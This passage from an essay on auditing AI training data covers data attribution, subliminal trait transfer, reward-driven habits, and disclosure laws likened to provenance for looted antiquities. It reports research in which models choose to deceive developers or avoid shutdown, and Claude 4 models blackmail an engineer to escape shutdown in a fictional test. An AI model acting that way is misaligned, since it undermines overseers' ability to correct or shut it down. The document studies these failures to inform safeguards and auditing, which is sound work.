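Removing the top 10 or 25 percent of examples and retraining usually worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing 10 percent of the data did not make the model use that combination less often. The main exception was that the model refused harmful requests less often.

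Poor scoring alone can't explain this, because some of the methods worked well in a control test. Rosser and Lee tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless examples, and it then gave broadly harmful answers 18.7 percent of the time. Of the 6,000 examples the language-model judge picked, 97 percent were risky, and retraining without those 6,000 cut the rate to zero. Removing the K-FAC version's picks only lowered the rate to 12.2 percent, compared with 13.9 percent after random removal.

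Other teams have also reduced or removed behaviors and abilities by filtering training data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an Olmo 2 model that learned during post-training to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the examples flagged by a probe and retraining the model significantly reduced this behavior. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining data and found this effective at removing medical ability, especially in larger models. Filters can recognize medical text, but they may not be able to recognize the text that teaches a habit such as arguing both sides.

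### Text about AI in the pretraining corpus

Tice and colleagues tested whether a model's behavior depends on how its pretraining text describes AI. They compared four models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus model-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the data. These documents described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

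The team then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, such as deceiving the AI's developers or avoiding a shutdown. Some scenarios came from articles and blog posts, and the added documents described AI systems in similar situations. Others came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents to match them.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
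|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the textbook scenarios, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. After all four models went through the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary one. The model with bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, so an auditor who finds a lot of text about dangerous AI in a corpus can't assume that it made the finished product worse.

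The timing of the good examples also mattered. After post-training, the misaligned share was 13.2 percent when they ran throughout pretraining, and 15.2 percent when a tenth as many appeared only near the end. A manifest should therefore record the stage at which each source entered training as well as its share of the tokens.

The experiment is strong evidence that pretraining text can change how a model behaves, but the exact figures are less reliable. The team had the resources for only one run of each kind, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in a real situation.

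Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a commercial model. In a fictional test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the safety training included too few situations in which the model acts through software tools, so the model fell back on expectations learned in pretraining, probably in part from science fiction about AI. Misaligned actions were more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

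The team trained an experimental model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI characters. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further training. This is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the cause, because new stories can improve behaviour even if the old ones didn't cause the problem. Tice and colleagues' filtered model makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible.

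### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The text that changes a model's behavior may not mention the behavior at all. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

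1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student for its favorite animal. It answered "cat" much more often than before.

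The effect is fragile. The students used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The preference was strongest when that set was of medium size, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights. The preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. In one test with wolves, the student named a wolf in 50.4 percent of answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 percent with no system prompt. The untuned model's rate was 8.9 percent.

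Calling the effect an artifact may be too dismissive, though. Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI models that they tuned through the company's own service, whose workings OpenAI doesn't disclose. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight more kinds of task. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related preferences also rise in the student, often by more than the preference it shares with the teacher. An auditor who tests a student only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss the larger change.

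The number lists seem to pass on a preference only when the teacher and student share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a Qwen model trained on numbers from an OLMo model that favoured cats chose cats 1.2 percent of the time, down from 2.0 percent before training. All these experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't show that the same thing happens in pretraining, where such data would be a small part of the mix.

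Ordinary written answers can pass traits between models that have different starting points. Draganov and colleagues' poisoning experiments showed this for planted preferences, and Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* shows it for unplanned traits. The team took 10,000 prompts from Ai2's post-training data, collected answers from several models, and fine-tuned copies of Gemini 3 Flash on the different sets of answers. The model tuned on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both behaviors were much rarer in models tuned on Ai2's original answers or on those of two other companies' models.

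The team next looked at the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or Ai2's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Ai2's removed most of the model's confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. The team suspects that after a deletion the model still learns the behaviour from traces of it in the remaining Gemini answers, whereas a replacement gives the model a different example to follow.

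### Recording which model wrote the data

An auditor could read all those number lists and find nothing wrong, so model-written data needs a record of its lineage. The record should identify the exact version of the model that wrote each item, the base model behind it, the full instructions, including any system prompt, and any text the model was rewriting. It should also describe how the developer filtered the results. A developer that used another company's service usually can't hash the weights, but it can record the model's name and the date of each request.

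A single provenance entry for a whole dataset may be too coarse. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the original answers in Google DeepMind's experiment. If one of them turned out to have a serious fault, a developer that had recorded only "model-written" would have to discard or recheck all the answers.

If the model that wrote the exercises in the worked example shares a base model with the audited model, the auditor should read the exercises and also test the model that wrote them for unusual preferences. If that model was tuned on another model's output, the auditor should trace the chain of models back as far as the records allow, as a curator would trace a statue's previous owners.

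### Many weak causes, and causes after pretraining

Some behaviors don't come from a small set of documents. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, and it got 20.5 percent of 3,221 facts right. For each fact the model had learned, they removed the sentences they could find that linked the two names in the fact, then trained a new model on the remaining text. The new model still got 17.3 percent of them right. Rosser and Lee tuned a model only on coding problems, and it still learned to argue both sides of an issue. They suspect that earlier training had already taught the model to act like an assistant, and that tuning on almost any set of helpful answers brings out the whole assistant character.

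Post-training can also create habits that the pretraining corpus doesn't explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". The reward used to train that personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. A search of the pretraining data would no doubt have found plenty of fairy tales, but it would have missed the effect of this reward.

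The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. GPT-5.5 never had that setting but used the word "goblin" even more, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in its fine-tuning data. OpenAI attributes this to developers reusing a model's answers as training data, which can reinforce a rewarded habit. An audit of GPT-5.5 would need records of where that data came from and how the habit was rewarded over time, which a list of web pages would not include.

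An auditor can narrow the search by testing saved copies of the model from each stage of training. If the sleeping pill first appears in answers after post-training, the data and rewards from that stage are the best place to start. The timing isn't conclusive, because a base model may have learned about the pill but be bad at answering questions. In Rosser and Lee's tests, the model gave a usable answer only 14.5 percent of the time before tuning.

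The auditor can then test a whole source, such as the forum posts, by removing it. Adding it to a corpus that lacks it shows whether it can produce the behavior. When Rosser and Lee removed the highest-scoring examples, refusals became rarer, and when they added such examples to the coding problems, refusals returned.

The auditor might report that the model recommended the sleeping pill in 12 percent of answers about insomnia, and that this rate averaged 3 percent in five training runs without the forum posts but 11 percent in runs that left out the same amount of random text instead. These invented results would be good evidence that the forum posts as a group were largely responsible. They wouldn't show which posts were responsible or that anyone wrote one to influence the model.

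## Disclosure laws, registers and outside enforcement

An auditor can retrain a model without the forum posts only if the developer provides its corpus, code and settings. Few developers would give a critic all of this, and neither California nor the European Union requires them to publish it. Art dealers were just as reluctant to open their files. Much of what museums now know about looted antiquities in their collections comes from dealers' records that police seized.

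### Records that nobody volunteered

In September 1995, Swiss and Italian police searched the Italian dealer Giacomo Medici's storage rooms at the Geneva Freeport, a customs-free warehouse complex, and found thousands of photographs. Some were Polaroids of vases and statues in pieces, with soil still on them. Others showed the same objects after restoration, and sometimes on display in a museum. Medici kept the pictures for his own business, so they showed more than a buyer would have seen. Some were on a type of Polaroid film that went on sale only in 1972, so any object they showed with fresh soil on it had almost certainly been dug up after the 1970 convention. A court in Rome convicted Medici in 2004.

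Police later seized similar archives from the dealers Gianfranco Becchina and Robin Symes. Italian investigators did much of the matching of photographs to objects, which restorers had since cleaned and repaired. The archaeologist Christos Tsirogiannis has also spent years comparing the photographs with auction catalogues and museum displays. The photographs helped Italy persuade the Metropolitan Museum in 2006 to return a Greek bowl painted by Euphronios, which the museum had bought in 1972.

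Prosecutors could compel reluctant owners to give up objects. The Manhattan District Attorney's office set up an antiquities trafficking unit in 2017. In December 2021 the office announced that the collector Michael Steinhardt had surrendered 180 antiquities, which it valued at $70 million, and had accepted a lifetime ban on buying more. By the end of 2024 it put the unit's total recoveries at more than 5,000 objects. These are the office's own figures, and they aren't a count of proven thefts, because many owners gave up objects without a trial. Still, the trade's own rules had achieved much less. Half the entries in the museums' registry of exceptions had no checkable date before 2008.

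The seized archives cover only a few dealers, so an object that appears in none of them may still be looted. The police have also never published them in full. Auction houses complain that they can't check an object against pictures they aren't allowed to see, and researchers reply that the houses could ask the police before a sale. Both have a point. Secrecy protects investigations, but it means only a handful of people can match objects to the pictures.

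### What California requires

For training data, lawmakers have so far relied on developers to describe their own files. California's Assembly Bill 2013, known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) and Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) set out the twelve topics that each summary must cover:

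1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information
9. any cleaning or processing, and the reason for it
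10. the period of collection, and whether it continues
11. when the developer first used the data
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law applies retroactively to systems released since 1 January 2022. It also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it. It exempts systems used solely for security, for flying aircraft, or for national defence.

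These questions are sensible, but a developer can answer them very briefly. Shen and colleagues quote OpenAI's summary, which lists its sources as "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", along with users, human trainers and synthetic data. Popular AI adds that the summary covers OpenAI's systems as a group and says that collection began around 2018.

If the developer in the worked example published the same sentence, the newspaper archive and the broker's forum posts would both count as data from third parties. A reader couldn't tell that one had a contract and a matching delivery log while the other had a single invoice. The summary also wouldn't show what share of training each source made up, which model trained on it, or who had handled it before the developer did. A start date of 2018 wouldn't show when people wrote the forum posts. The summary would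 support only a stated date, and a reader couldn't use it to check that the list is complete.

Google acknowledges in its summary that its datasets may include copyrighted material, which it uses under licences "or pursuant to law". Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's summary the most detailed of the three because it gives some information on how the company acquires and processes data. They judged none of the summaries specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

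The summaries have some use. Popular AI notes that an illustrator might find a dataset's name and collection period in one, and could then search that dataset for a drawing. The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

### The European summary

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025 and has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary for an older model doesn't yet show a breach.

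The template requires more than California does. Providers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the most heavily used web domains, generally the top 10 percent by amount of content collected. The list helps a large newspaper, which can look for its own domain. It is much less useful in an audit for poisoning, because a small blog with an open comment section could easily be in the other 90 percent. The template also doesn't require a list of individual works. A provider can fill in the collection dates and still leave it unclear when the data ends, as OpenAI did in its summary for GPT-6 Astra.

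The European and California rules differ far more in their penalties than in their disclosure forms. A breach of the European rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, but California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each missing summary as one violation, a developer with twenty undocumented systems would owe up to $50,000. A court might count violations differently, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law. Even so, a large developer may well find that publishing no summary costs less than the lawsuits a frank one could invite.

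### Three gaps between disclosure and accountability

Shen and colleagues explain why such laws tend to disappoint. They first distinguish five levels of disclosure, each of which would let an auditor do something different.

| Level | What the developer provides | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data | Learn what the developer says it used |
| 1b | A description of how it got the data, including suppliers and licences | Contact the suppliers, if it names them |
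| 2a | Yes-or-no answers about whether an item is in the data | Look for a known book or test question |
| 2b | Samples or parts of the data | Check dates and licences in those parts |
| 2c | All the data | Search for anything, including unexpected material |

They call the first problem a specification gap, meaning that a law demands less information than its goal requires. People need level 2a information to learn whether a model trained on their name or their novel, and level 2b or 2c to learn whether the data represents the population. The public summaries in both laws provide only level 1. California's legislature made its bill vaguer after industry objected, changing "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary".

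Even level 2c doesn't settle a completeness claim, since a developer can hand over "all" its data and keep back a folder.

The enforcement gap is that no one can both make companies comply and check what they publish. Shen and colleagues compare data summaries with American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal agencies later stopped this random testing, and the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

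Food is easier to inspect than training data. An inspector can buy a carton of juice and send it to a laboratory without asking the manufacturer, but no laboratory test can recover a list of sources from a model's weights. A regulator for training data needs access to the developer's files to do even what the food inspectors did in 1994.

Private lawsuits do little to enforce disclosure in California. A plaintiff has to show a financial loss caused by the failure to disclose, which is harder than showing a loss from the copying itself. Even a successful plaintiff can win only an injunction or restitution.

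The impact gap remains even when a summary is accurate. Few customers will read it, and those who do may find that every good model was trained on much the same web data. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After a law required American food companies to label sesame as an allergen, some added sesame to their products and listed it, because that was safer than promising there was none. A developer could similarly say that every dataset "may include" copyrighted text, as Google's summary nearly does.

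This account may slightly understate what labels can do. Many American food manufacturers cut trans fats around the time they had to start listing them, though they also had other reasons. Shoppers could compare a single trans fat number between two packets, but the California summaries contain nothing that can be compared in that way. Shen and colleagues recommend a standard format and rules designed for intermediaries such as journalists, researchers and litigants, who can read the summaries for everyone else. Tsirogiannis has played that role for antiquities.

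### The developers' case

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013. A day later it posted a limited summary as a precaution.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets. If rivals learned which sources they lacked, they would go and get them. The company concludes that forced publication would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argues that the law compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and never defines "dataset" or how detailed a summary has to be. Consumers, on its account, would learn more from test results than from a list of sources.

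The trade-secret argument against disclosure is partly right. Choosing and weighting data is expensive and valuable work, and any competitor can copy Ai2's data mix because Ai2 published it. A company that depends on selling its models has a good reason to keep its mix secret. But LawAI, a legal research organization, points out that specific "nuts and bolts" information is easier to defend as a trade secret than general information. Companies therefore have a weaker objection to publishing a vaguer summary, but auditors can also learn less from it.

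On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not identified anything distinctive about its own. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". A company in this position must describe its secret well enough to defend it, which risks revealing it, though courts can receive such details under seal.

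The speech argument did better. American courts apply strict scrutiny to many laws that compel speech, and few laws survive it. They apply a more lenient test to commercial speech, such as factual information about a product. Bernal thought the lenient test probably applied to the summaries because they help people choose between AI systems. According to PPC Land, he still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, partly because California had yet to show that the law requires no more than necessary. He considered the vagueness claim premature and observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

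xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It argued there that "consumer curiosity" is too weak an interest to justify compelled speech, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports. The attorney general called the summaries "classic commercial speech". The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief on the state's side, which argues that transparency laws of this kind should face only a relaxed test.

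The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair, because the law's twelve topics are only a minimum. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, so developers still have to post summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

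A narrow ruling on xAI's pleadings would matter mainly to xAI, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling could also threaten other transparency rules, including those in SB 53, California's safety law for the most advanced models. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a demand to speak to the public and distinguished that from a duty to report to the government, which suggests that lawmakers could require confidential reports instead. Such a requirement would probably be easier to defend in court, and it would answer much of the trade-secret objection if the agency kept the secrets.

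### Lists without reasons

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even more detailed lists of a dataset's contents wouldn't explain why someone chose them, and people need those reasons to challenge the choice. Orr gives the example of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all run their own web crawlers. Outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Earlier research found that the rules for finding and prioritizing pages can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. A list of the collected pages would show this imbalance but not the rule that caused it.

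Orr also criticizes documentation written at the end of a project, because it presents improvised decisions as a tidy plan and readers never learn that anyone considered an alternative.

This is another argument for the running log that Ojewale and colleagues proposed, in which staff record their reasons at the time. Because reasons are easier to invent than hashes, an auditor should check each stated reason against what the developer did at the time, including which other sources it turned down.

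The AI Act already requires some of this. Providers must keep technical documentation of how they obtained and selected their data and their rationale for key design choices, and must give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Most readers of the public summaries will never see this documentation. A regulator with access could ask for drafts and dates to check whether the provider wrote the rationale before building the model.

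### What lawsuits have uncovered

Copyright plaintiffs have obtained records that no summary contains. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Discovery in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which authors filed in 2024, showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online collections. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that year to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 eligible works.

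These files resemble Medici's Polaroids. Employees made them for internal use, and they came out only because a court had power over the company. A book in a developer's library doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it, just as a photograph of a vase in a dealer's warehouse doesn't establish who dug it up. Alsup noted, for example, that Anthropic had kept pirated copies even after deciding not to use them for training.

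Discovery is a poor substitute for an audit, though. Plaintiffs ask about their own works, so discovery in a case about novels may never cover forum posts. Protective orders keep much of the material secret. A settlement ends the search and can even remove evidence. The Bartz settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files. That is a reasonable remedy for authors, but an auditor later investigating the company's models would need the files' hashes and acquisition records to have been kept.

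A search of training data can also miss relevant text. In another case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the court let authors' representatives inspect training data. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who searches for exact word sequences, as a lawyer might, would miss paraphrases and translations, as the standard searches for leaked test questions do.

A court can't easily establish that a disclosure is complete either. In September 2026 a federal judge in California considered Meta's list of the magazines it had used in training, which named nine issues from a 17-year period. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used only those nine. The judge's doubt is reasonable, but identifying any other issues would require a search of Meta's storage, and the plaintiffs had been relying on Meta to do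 that.

xAI cites the protective order in Tremblay as evidence that training data is a valuable secret. The order also shows that outsiders can inspect such data without publishing it, which weakens the case for refusing all access.

### Who should hold the keys

A regulator has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, compare developers' accounts of a shared supplier, and punish false answers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request information from providers, evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts. But regulators usually lack staff. The food agencies gave up random checks even though they employed many scientists, and Shen and colleagues think few government bodies have much AI expertise.

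Accredited auditors could supply the expertise, as accountants do when they examine company finances. But a developer might hire whichever firm asks the fewest questions, so the regulator should assign the auditor and set the fee, which the developer would pay into a common fund. Auditors should also have to report any refusal of access. Otherwise a developer could end an awkward audit and hire someone else, much as an owner might move an antiquity to a country with easier export rules.

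A sealed deposit would preserve training data for auditors even if the developer deleted its own copy. When training ends, the developer would place an encrypted copy of the corpus, the manifest and the logs with a library or similar institution. The key could be split so that any two of the developer, the library and a court could open the deposit. The library then couldn't read the files alone, and the developer couldn't block access by losing its part of the key. Ten trillion tokens at about four bytes each come to 40 terabytes, so storage isn't a serious obstacle. Security is a bigger worry, because one break-in could expose several companies' data and a great deal of personal information. Lawmakers would also have to settle whether a library may hold copies of pirated books as evidence. Where a full deposit is too risky, the developer could deposit only the hashes and keep the files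 under a legal duty to preserve them, although it could then destroy the files and accept the penalty.

The fourth option is a public register, which opens scrutiny to people no regulator would think to appoint. Gerstenblith could measure the weakness of museums' evidence only because AAMD's registry was open. A register for models could list the combined Merkle root and its commitment date, the auditor's name, the share of tokens with each grade of evidence, and every later correction, without revealing the recipe for the training data. Publishers could also use the register to ask an auditor to search the corpus for a passage, with a limit on queries to prevent competitors from reconstructing the corpus.

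These designs work best together. In the case of the broker's forum posts, the public register would show that 15 percent of the tokens came from a source with no public evidence for its stated date. The auditor would read the invoice and sample the posts. If the auditor found mentions of events from after 2019, the regulator could demand the broker's payment records and ask other developers whether they had bought the same files. The deposit would preserve the posts in case a court needed them after the broker had closed.

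An undeclared source would not appear in any of these places, and employees are the most likely to know about it. The case of the Metropolitan Museum's gilded coffin began with an informant, and a developer's engineers know which folders were used in a training run. Any scheme should let engineers report a missing source to the regulator without breaking a confidentiality agreement. The regulator should also inspect some developers at random every year, since a company that expects inspectors only after a complaint has little reason to keep records that could support a complaint.
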